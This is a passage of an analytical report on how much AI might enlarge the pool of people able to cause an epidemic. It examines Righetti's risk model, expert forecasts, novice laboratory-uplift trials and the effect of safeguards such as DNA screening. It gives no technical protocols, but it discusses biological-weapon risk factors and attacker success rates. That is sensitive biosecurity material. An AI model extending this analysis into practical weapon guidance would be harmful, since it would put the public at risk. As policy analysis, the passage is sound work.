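The same 100,000 newcomers could support a claim that AI has doubled the number of potential attackers or multiplied it by several hundred, depending on the starting count. Esvelt's two figures, from consecutive years, give multipliers that differ by a factor of about five. CivAI's multipliers are just as sensitive to the starting count. With Esvelt's 2021 count, CivAI's total for 2025 would be a fortyfold increase instead of 6.7-fold, and its projection for 2028 would be three-hundredfold instead of fiftyfold.

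Montague's row is misleading in one respect, because few of the newcomers would pass his filters. If only one in a hundred had unsupervised access to a laboratory, their number would fall from 100,000 to 1,000 and his multiplier would fall to between about 6 and 9. Combining a strict count of current experts with a loose count of future novices produces a very large multiplier whether or not AI has changed much. AI Frontiers' comparison of top virologists with all AI users is an extreme example.

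Sharkey's and Montague's estimates show how large this kind of error could be. When both include industry, Sharkey's is 130 to 750 times Montague's. Although both specialists considered the same country and the same task, they disagree about the present by more than the hundredfold increase that the boldest versions of the claim predict.

Esvelt estimates that secure screening of all synthetic DNA orders would reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. If so, screening could roughly offset a hundredfold increase due to AI in the number of people able to make a dangerous virus, provided that it worked as well against people who relied on AI as against experts.

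A multiplier also doesn't show how many people it applies to, so a larger multiplier can accompany a much smaller danger. The tripling that Sharkey's assumptions allow would take the academic pool from about 8,000 people to 25,000. The tenfold increase that Montague's allow would take his pool from about 55 to 550. If one capable person in a million tried to make such a weapon each year, a rate invented for illustration, Sharkey's tripling would take the United States from one attempt every 120 years to one every 40. Montague's tenfold increase would take it from one every 18,000 years to one every 1,800.

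## The model behind the tenfold figure

A count of capable people doesn't show how likely an attack is. Righetti's model, the most detailed public one, uses the number of people who could make a dangerous virus to estimate the yearly chance that one of them starts an epidemic. In his main scenario, AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent.

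The model covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, make and release a known virus, killing more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could make more difference to them than to a state program. His multiplier is therefore a poor guide to better-equipped groups, which would probably gain less. An article in TIME criticizes the whole field for concentrating on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and paying much less attention to other threats.

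### Six factors and three groups

Righetti multiplies six factors. He starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Multiplying this number by the laboratory and operational success rates gives the capable pool. The pool times the willingness rate gives the expected number of attacks per year, and multiplying that by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic gives the yearly risk of an epidemic. The last factor is the number of deaths in an epidemic.

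He estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for science graduates, and for everyone else who could afford the equipment.

| Before AI | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success rate | 67% | 26% | 26% |
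| Capable people | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Willingness rate, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The other two factors are the same for everyone: a 20 percent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

The headcounts are the most reliable inputs. American universities award about 435,000 science bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti counts 25 years of graduates, which allows for smaller classes in the past and for forgotten skills. He assumes that 60 percent of these people have enough money and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

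The evidence for the laboratory success rates is much weaker. A survey of experts and skilled forecasters implies a success rate of about 1 percent for science graduates, and an earlier panel of 12 experts estimated 0 to 5 percent. A rough comparison with error rates in other technical work gives only 0.02 percent.

Righetti relies partly on distant analogies to estimate the chance of operational success. In one study, 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, but only two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target. He thinks about 20 percent of ordinary novices would succeed at this stage. He adjusts the figure upward because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually able and determined.

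The report's summary table mislabels this factor. It lists 67 percent for PhDs and 33 percent for the other groups as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but these are success rates. If the label were right, the pool would be about 278,000 people instead of 89,000, and PhDs would be worse than novices at avoiding capture. The report also gives three different rates for graduates: 26 percent in the detailed tables, 33 percent in the summary and 50 percent in the text. The calculations here use 26 percent, which comes closest to reproducing the published results.

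The three groups add up to 124,100 people, more than Righetti's total of 89,000. He ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range of values, so his totals don't exactly match the products of his best guesses. He also puts the laboratory success rate of the "others" at 0.05 percent in one table, which would lower the sum to about 98,000. In 90 percent of the simulations, the pool was between 23,000 and 405,000 people.

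### Where the tenfold increase comes from

Righetti invented two test results to see what they would imply, and then changed the model to match. In this scenario, AI passes both tests. The first is a randomized trial in which science graduates have three months to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI raises the share who succeed from 1 percent to 11 percent. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

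| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Capable people before | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Capable people with AI | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,200 |
| Increase | 2 times | 11 times | 10 times | 9.1 times |

The tenfold increase is therefore an assumption of the model, and a different trial result would change it. If AI raised graduates' success by two points instead of ten, and the other groups' gains were also a fifth as large, the pool would grow only 2.6-fold.

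Nearly half of the newly capable people have no science degree. In his note on the scenario, Righetti explains why he changed the figures for PhDs and graduates but doesn't mention this group. A trial with graduates would provide little evidence about this group either. If these people gained nothing from AI, the pool would grow 5.4-fold.

The second test does not change the size of the pool. Righetti leaves the operational success rates unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people with planning, but those who reached this stage because of AI would be less capable than those who reached it without AI.

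The trial may also overstate how much would-be attackers would gain. Its participants would have three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32 percent of people who put in a month's effort would continue that long. His 1 percent estimate for graduates before AI already accounts for people who give up, but he adds the trial's full ten-point gain to it. If only the 32 percent benefited, the average gain would be 3.2 points, and applying the same discount to every group would reduce the increase in the pool to 3.6-fold. That discount is too large, because people who continued past three months would probably gain more than ten points. The right figure is probably between 3.6-fold and the model's tenfold.

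In 90 percent of the simulations with AI, the pool was between 206,000 and 4.87 million, which overlaps with the range without AI. Much of the uncertainty is about quantities that affect both totals equally, such as the number of graduates with enough money, so the overlap doesn't mean that the pool might fail to grow.

### Why risk rises less than the pool

Before AI, PhDs make up only 16 percent of the people capable of an attack. But Righetti considers them ten times as willing to attack as science graduates and 30 times as willing as the others, so they account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks. AI only doubles the number of capable PhDs, and its largest effect is on the groups Righetti thinks are least likely to attack.

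He doubles the novices' willingness rates, which offsets part of this. With AI, the graduates' rate rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million and the others' from 0.01 to 0.02. The next table shows his calculation with and without the doubling.

| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | Before AI | With AI | With AI, no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By biology PhDs | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| By science graduates | 1.6 | 34.3 | 17.2 |
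| By others | 0.5 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Total | 8.1 | 56.8 | 34.4 |
| Increase | | 7.0 times | 4.2 times |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 1.1% | 0.69% |

Without the doubling, risk would rise about 4.2-fold instead of sevenfold. With the summary table's operational success rate of 33 percent, it would rise 4.7-fold. Righetti gives no data for the doubling.

The increase in risk also depends on how willing each group is compared with the others. The table below leaves out the doubling and applies different assumptions about willingness to the same 9.1-fold growth in the pool.

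| Assumption about willingness | Increase in risk |
|---|---|
| PhDs 100 times as willing as everyone else | 2.4 times |
| Righetti's rates | 4.2 times |
| All groups equally willing | 9.1 times |
| PhDs a tenth as willing as everyone else | 10.3 times |

The first row is close to the typical answers in the survey Righetti used, and the last row is closer to Amodei's view that experts are less inclined to attack than other people. But even if PhDs never attacked, risk would rise only 10.5-fold, because most of the capable people in the model are novices to begin with. Risk could grow much faster than the pool only if AI made people more willing to attack as well as more able to.

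Righetti's own experiments with the model show the same interaction. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent, with everything else unchanged, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000.

### How he set the willingness rates

Righetti had no direct way to measure willingness, so he compared several kinds of evidence.

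| Evidence | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past plots with CBRN weapons | about 0.01 for science graduates |
| Other rare violence, such as plots against US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Number of people with beliefs that could justify an epidemic | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | at most 1 to 100 for PhDs, 0.01 to 100 for graduates |

For the first row, he found 13 cases since 1993 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. Roughly half of those whose education is known had been to college. That implies six or seven cases among about 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or about one per 100 million graduates a year. He gave the survey less weight, partly because two respondents' answers implied that one person in a thousand would try.

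Righetti's rate for PhDs, 0.3 per million, is about the same as his estimate of the rate at which commercial pilots have attempted murder-suicide with an airliner. But a pilot can act on a sudden impulse, whereas Righetti counts only people who would work on an epidemic weapon for at least a month. He also considers epidemic terrorism more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicide, though he says this about people in general rather than PhDs.

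The report also uses two rates that differ by a factor of 30. Its tables assume 0.03 attempts a year per million science graduates, but its appendix concludes that a given person's chance of making a serious attempt is about one in a billion per year. At the higher rate, the world's 20 million graduates would make an attempt about every 20 months, and people without science degrees would add two a year. At the lower rate, the graduates would make one attempt in 50 years. The 13 recorded cases amount to fewer than one every two years, and few of those people wanted an epidemic. The higher rate can therefore be right only if most attempts go unrecorded, which is possible given the gaps in the incident databases.

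An arithmetic error may explain part of the difference. In the main text, Righetti gives the rate of plots against US presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, which produces the 0.1 per million in the table. The appendix gives one per 400 million, based on the same 32 plots. The appendix is right, because about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is roughly 14 billion person-years.

If all three groups were 30 times less willing than the tables assume, AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but from a baseline of about 0.005 percent a year. If only the novices were less willing, PhDs would account for nearly all of the risk and AI would roughly double it.

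### Where a hundredfold increase could come from

In the model, science graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than 100 to one overall, but by only about five to one among those who could succeed today. That is why Righetti's best guesses fall well short of a hundredfold increase.

The result is very different if hardly any graduates can succeed today. The table adds the scenario's ten percentage points to different starting rates.

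| Graduates' laboratory success before AI | With AI | Increase among graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (the top of Righetti's range) | 14% | 3.5 times |
| 1% (his best guess) | 11% | 11 times |
| 0.1% (the bottom of his range) | 10.1% | 101 times |
| 0.02% (his comparison with other technical work) | 10.02% | about 500 times |

The model can therefore produce a hundredfold increase among graduates if it starts from a lower estimate of what they can do now. AI gives them the same help in every row, and about the same number of people end up capable. The whole pool would grow less because it also includes PhDs. Even if no novice could succeed today, the scenario's gains would enlarge the whole pool only 51-fold.

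More powerful AI could also enlarge the pool nearly a hundredfold. Suppose it made every graduate, and all 200 million people without a science degree, as capable in the laboratory as a biology PhD is today. If PhDs also improved to 40 percent, the pool would grow about 93-fold, to more than 11 million people. At Righetti's original willingness rates, the yearly risk would rise only 18-fold, because most of the people added would be from the least willing group.

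Enlarging the pool is only one way AI could make attacks more dangerous. In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The pool stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### What other forecasters estimated

Eleven people reviewed the model in the spring of 2025. Six were subject experts, chosen to represent different views, and five were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They read Righetti's draft before giving their own numbers, so their answers are not independent of his.

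| | Capable pool | Increase | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 to 981,000 | 11 times | 0.15% to 1.05% | 7 times |
| Median expert reviewer | 75,000 to 350,000 | 4.7 times | 0.2% to 0.6% | 3 times |

The expert reviewers started from nearly the same pool as Righetti but expected less than half as much growth, even though reading his draft may have biased their estimates toward his. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 a year to 7,000. Righetti describes their estimates as similar to his own, and the ranges do overlap widely.

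This affects the practical conclusion. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion and considers enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". At the same value per life, the experts' estimate of 2,000 additional deaths comes to about $17 billion.

The reviewers' comments explain some of the difference. One didn't expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and another thought the cost of materials and equipment would limit the increase. Three chose not to raise the willingness rates in the AI scenario or questioned doing so, and one called the step "too speculative". Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees are less likely than others to become violent extremists, while two thought the opposite. Five doubted that the operational success rate was a useful factor.

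Several of Righetti's inputs came from a larger survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

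These figures include accidents and attacks by larger groups, so they should be higher than Righetti's. But they count only epidemics with at least ten times as many deaths, which should make them lower. The fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold, but the survey provides little support for his figure for the pool, because its questions were about risk under a different condition.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which is no higher than their estimate if AI only did well on a written test. Yet the first scenario would be an enormous change, since other answers in the survey imply that only about 1 percent of science graduates could succeed without AI. Either the experts thought that unwillingness and other obstacles would keep attacks rare even among millions of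 capable people, or they didn't compare the two scenarios closely.

A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition, either. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. If they imagined it happening by early 2026, they may also have imagined AI improving faster in other ways, so the 1.5 percent could include the risk from those improvements. In fact, OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

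Forecasters in a later survey about laboratory uplift also expected risk to rise much less than ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### What safeguards would change

Righetti's results are pre-mitigation, meaning he calculates them as if AI developers and suppliers added no further safeguards. He did this so that decision-makers could see how much harm safeguards might prevent. The 1.05 percent is therefore not a forecast of the risk if companies and governments respond to the danger.

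The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives some idea of the difference. Participants considered two safeguards together. The first was that developers would keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The second was that major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, these measures lowered the median expert's estimate from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent, close to the original 0.3 percent.

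By this estimate, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If they did the same in Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about 1.6-fold, from 0.15 percent to about 0.25 percent, instead of sevenfold, to 1.05 percent.

In the model, restrictions on AI reduce how many people get its help. If they blocked nine-tenths of the gain in laboratory success for each group, the capable pool would grow 1.8-fold instead of 9.1-fold. Screening makes the operational stage harder for everyone, including experts who don't need AI, so it could lower the risk even if AI turned out to be of little use to attackers. If it halved every group's operational success rate, the pool with AI would be 4.6 times the original instead of 9.1 times.

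These estimates assume that the safeguards work as intended. A company can't enforce restrictions on a model once others can download and modify it, which is why the survey's first safeguard required proprietary models. The experts' forecast also depends on governments passing and enforcing screening laws.

More recent expert discussions broadly agree with the survey. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at a January 2026 meeting favored several layers of defense, including controls on AI models, screening and better preparation for outbreaks. Many were confident that such measures could reduce risk now. The experts also found it hard to set a credible baseline for measuring AI's effect, the same difficulty Righetti had with his starting values.

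### How much expert judgment can settle

Forecasts of very rare events are hard to check, and experts disagree widely about them. An earlier tournament asked participants for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by the end of 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports median estimates of 1.22 percent among experts and 0.25 percent among superforecasters, even after the participants had discussed the question. The experts' estimate may be higher because studying the subject gave them a better understanding of the danger, or because people who worry about pandemics are more likely to become experts.

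In the later survey on laboratory uplift, the superforecasters predicted the outcome of a trial with novices more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. Most participants then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. The superforecasters' accuracy is a reason to give them more weight on laboratory success, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge how many people would want to start an epidemic.

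The estimates in Righetti's review became more uncertain at each step between having the ability and causing harm. Reviewers' high estimates for the number of capable people were typically about ten times their low estimates. The high estimates were about 100 times the low ones for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 times for expected deaths. Agreement between the medians can hide this uncertainty. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap.

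Waiting to see whether epidemics occur would do little to narrow the estimate of the final risk. A yearly chance of 0.15 percent means one epidemic about every 670 years on average, and 1.05 percent means one every 95. Ten years without an epidemic would be only about 9 percent more likely at the lower rate than at the higher one, and it would take about 330 years without one to favor the lower rate by 20 to one. Researchers can much sooner test the assumption that produces the tenfold increase in the pool, which is about how many novices succeed in a laboratory with AI's help.

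## What trials with novices show

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested how many novices could complete core laboratory tasks with AI's help. About 5 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers have found much larger effects on written and computer-based work, more than fourfold in one study. Neither kind of result converts directly into a number of potential attackers.

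### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as a senior author, describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area and defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and most studied science or engineering. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

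Both groups could work in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The internet group had search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before anyone knew who was in which group.

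The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones and learn the equipment by themselves. They could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

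Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The table shows the completion rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the intervals from Hong and colleagues. A 95 percent interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
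|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, so no single row establishes that AI helped. The overall pattern is more favorable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63 percent of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant by itself, but the researchers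 did not correct for comparing several tasks.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model gives a 78 percent probability that AI helped at all.

Researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Far fewer could assemble DNA or produce virus, so tacit knowledge may be a bigger barrier for some tasks than for others.

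Specialists did not foresee this. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices' performance the most, both with and without AI. Only 17 virologists took part, so their median estimate is imprecise. Still, their error is a reason not to rely on specialists' guesses about what beginners can do. Many of the success rates used to estimate the number of capable people come from such guesses.

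### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial was much less sensitive than intended. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent.

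Those chances apply to any trial with this many participants and this success rate. The actual result is stronger evidence against a large effect, because the AI group had a slightly lower success rate than the group without AI. If the true rate without AI were 6.6 percent and AI added ten percentage points, only about one trial in 400 would produce four or fewer successes in an AI group of 77 people.

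In Righetti's model, a roughly tenfold larger pool of potential attackers requires a gain of ten points among science graduates. The upper end of the trial's interval is 6.9 points, so mid-2025 AI models probably fell short of that gain on these tasks.

Righetti imagined three months of work toward a virus as complex as influenza, while Active Site's participants had eight weeks and worked with a virus generally considered simpler. If AI adds little on easier tasks, it is unlikely to add ten points on harder ones. But more time might have favored the AI group, since more of its members had reached the later steps when the trial ended.

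The trial also limits how large the increase could be. If 6.6 percent of a group can already succeed without AI, even perfect help could increase the number of successes only about 15-fold, so a hundredfold increase within that group is impossible. A harder task would have a lower starting rate, so a larger increase would be possible. Righetti, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), considers measuring what novices can do without AI one of the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed about it so much.

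### Bad advice and unpracticed hands

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. The novices may have done poorly because they couldn't carry out its advice. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because they needed to see the work done.

Another explanation is that novices didn't know how to use the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in AI's usefulness, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

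Participants also got bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's notebooks and conversations. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

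But many of the 56 had requested several components, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41 percent of those 29, about twice the original rate.

This finding matters because bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and that they answer poorly worded questions better.

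If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If the number completing all three core tasks had also doubled, the AI group's completion rate would have been about 11 percent, four points above the internet group's, which is less than half of the ten-point gain. This rough estimate could be too high because people who chose correctly were probably also better in the laboratory, or too low because it leaves out any improvement in advice on the other tasks.

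Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, make a broader argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warning against relying on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory for security. The reanalysis partly supports this view, because planning errors accounted for many of the failures, but more than half of the people who planned correctly still failed.

### Tests of planning and computer work

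Most studies of uplift have tested what people can write or work out on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early ones from 2024. RAND asked teams to play attackers and write plans, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers at most mildly, by an amount that could have been due to chance.

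The RAND study included only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

In 2025, Anthropic found a larger effect in a trial of how well novices could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The same comparison lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one or two unusually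 able people can change the ratio considerably.

The Virology Capabilities Test uses difficult questions about laboratory problems to measure what an AI model knows, without involving novices. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas. GPT-6 Astra later scored about 56 percent on the same questions. A model's score indicates how good its advice could be, but the Active Site trial shows that such advice may do little to improve a beginner's finished work.

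Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, gave this test and seven other sets of tasks to 57 novices. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to long programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken.

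In the study, the AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or overruled good ones. With practice or better software, they might therefore get more help from the same models.

One weakness of the study is that much of its evidence comes from a few people answering many questions. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Another weakness is that some participants had experience testing AI models, which most novices lack.

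Zhang and colleagues conclude that more and more people "could access enough rare knowledge" to attempt misuse. Their results support that conclusion about knowledge, but they don't show that the number of people able to carry out an attack is growing, because nobody in the study had to make anything.

The much larger *Threshold Exceedance Framework* study, from July 2026, randomly assigned 527 teams to three groups and compared them across all four types of CBRN weapon. Sixty-seven specialists rated the teams' work without knowing which group had produced it. The overall uplift fell below the study's threshold for concern, and biology caused the least concern of the four.

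Developers have begun to test whether a new model helps novices more than existing models do. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Some used Beam, a new AI model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference between the two groups' results was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus.

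Both groups in that trial had AI, so it can't show how much AI helps compared with the internet. It can help determine whether one more model would add to the danger. But comparing each new model only with the one before may make every step look small, even while the total increase since 2022 becomes large. Anyone calculating a multiplier needs to keep the starting point fixed.

Chan and colleagues caution against comparing uplift figures from studies with such different designs. The figures of 4.16 for computer tasks and 1.32 for laboratory work are consistent with AI helping more with knowledge than with practical work. They don't prove a threefold difference, because the two studies had different participants, tasks and measures of success.

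### From uplift to a number of people

A 2.5-fold "uplift" can refer to scores, to the odds of success or to the number of people who succeed, and only the last is directly comparable to a multiplier on the number of potential attackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift study" because it doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect.

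The average score on a test and the number of people who pass it can grow by very different factors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that novices take a test marked out of 100, and that AI raises everyone's score by 30 points. The average rises from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the increase in the number of people who pass depends on the pass mark.

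| Pass mark | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | Increase in people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 98% | 2 times |
| 40 | 9% | 75% | 8 times |
| 60 | 0.4% | 25% | 66 times |
| 80 | 0.003% | 2.3% | about 700 times |

The same rise in the average score can double the number of people who pass, multiply it by hundreds, or add no one. If AI brought everyone to exactly 50, the average would rise just as much, but nobody would pass at 60. A model's own ability may limit scores in this way, since novices in the Zhang study often did worse than the AI models alone.

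No one knows what score a plan would need to produce a real weapon, or how well a good plan predicts success in the laboratory, so Anthropic's 2.53 can't be used as a multiplier. Amodei cited Anthropic's measurements as a sign that AI might double or triple the chance of success. If he was referring to this result, he treated a measure of planning as a measure of success.

Even when a trial counts successes, its result can be applied to another group as either a ratio or a percentage-point increase, and the two can give different estimates. Active Site's pooled ratio of 1.32 would raise a starting success rate of 6.6 percent by about 2.1 percentage points. Righetti's model starts from a rate of 1 percent for graduates. Multiplying that rate by 1.32 would raise it to 1.32 percent, while adding 2.1 points would raise it to about 3.1 percent.

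The next table applies both methods to the whole model. The ratio method multiplies every group's chance of success by the same factor. The percentage-point method gives each group the same fraction of the gain that Righetti assumed for it.

| Effect of AI in the trial | Growth of the pool, using the ratio | Growth of the pool, using percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate (1.32 times, or +2.1 points) | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
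| Upper end of its interval (2.35 times, or +8.9 points) | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |

By either method, the pool grows less than the 9.1-fold implied by Righetti's best guesses. The interval for the simple comparison of the two groups ends at 6.9 points, which would allow growth of up to 6.6-fold. At the upper end, the choice of method affects the result more than the choice between the pooled estimate and the simple comparison.

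Neither the percentage-point gain nor the ratio measured on one task generally carries over to a harder one, because harder tasks have more steps. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each step from 60 to 70 percent. On a one-step task, the chance of success rises by ten points, or about a sixth. On a task with ten independent steps, the chance of finishing rises from 0.6 to 2.8 percent, which is nearly a fivefold increase but a gain of only 2.2 points. Modest help with a long project can therefore multiply the number of people who finish it while adding few people.

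Gains compound in this way only if the same people benefit at each step. In the Active Site trial, 14 people in the AI group produced virus, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of those 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. AI may have helped more people with one task without helping them with the next. The numbers are too small to be sure, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change the main result.

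A small improvement in advice could also produce many more successes if most people are stuck at one step and AI removes it, because everyone who was ready for the next step would advance at once. The reanalysis suggests that choosing the DNA components was such a step for some participants. Averages across tasks don't show this, so researchers need to follow individuals through the whole sequence.

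The Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected risk to rise less than novices' ability. They put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1.3 percent if half of the AI group in a later trial completed the core tasks, compared with 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did. Ten times as many successes therefore corresponded to about four times the risk. The estimates include accidents, which depend less on what novices can do.

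### What a trial can't reproduce

The participants were paid volunteers who had no wish to hurt anyone, so the trials provide no information about the willingness rate. Their behavior may also differ from an attacker's. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 84 percent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who had worked for a month would still be working after three months. But the trial's rules prohibited participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, which a determined attacker would surely do.

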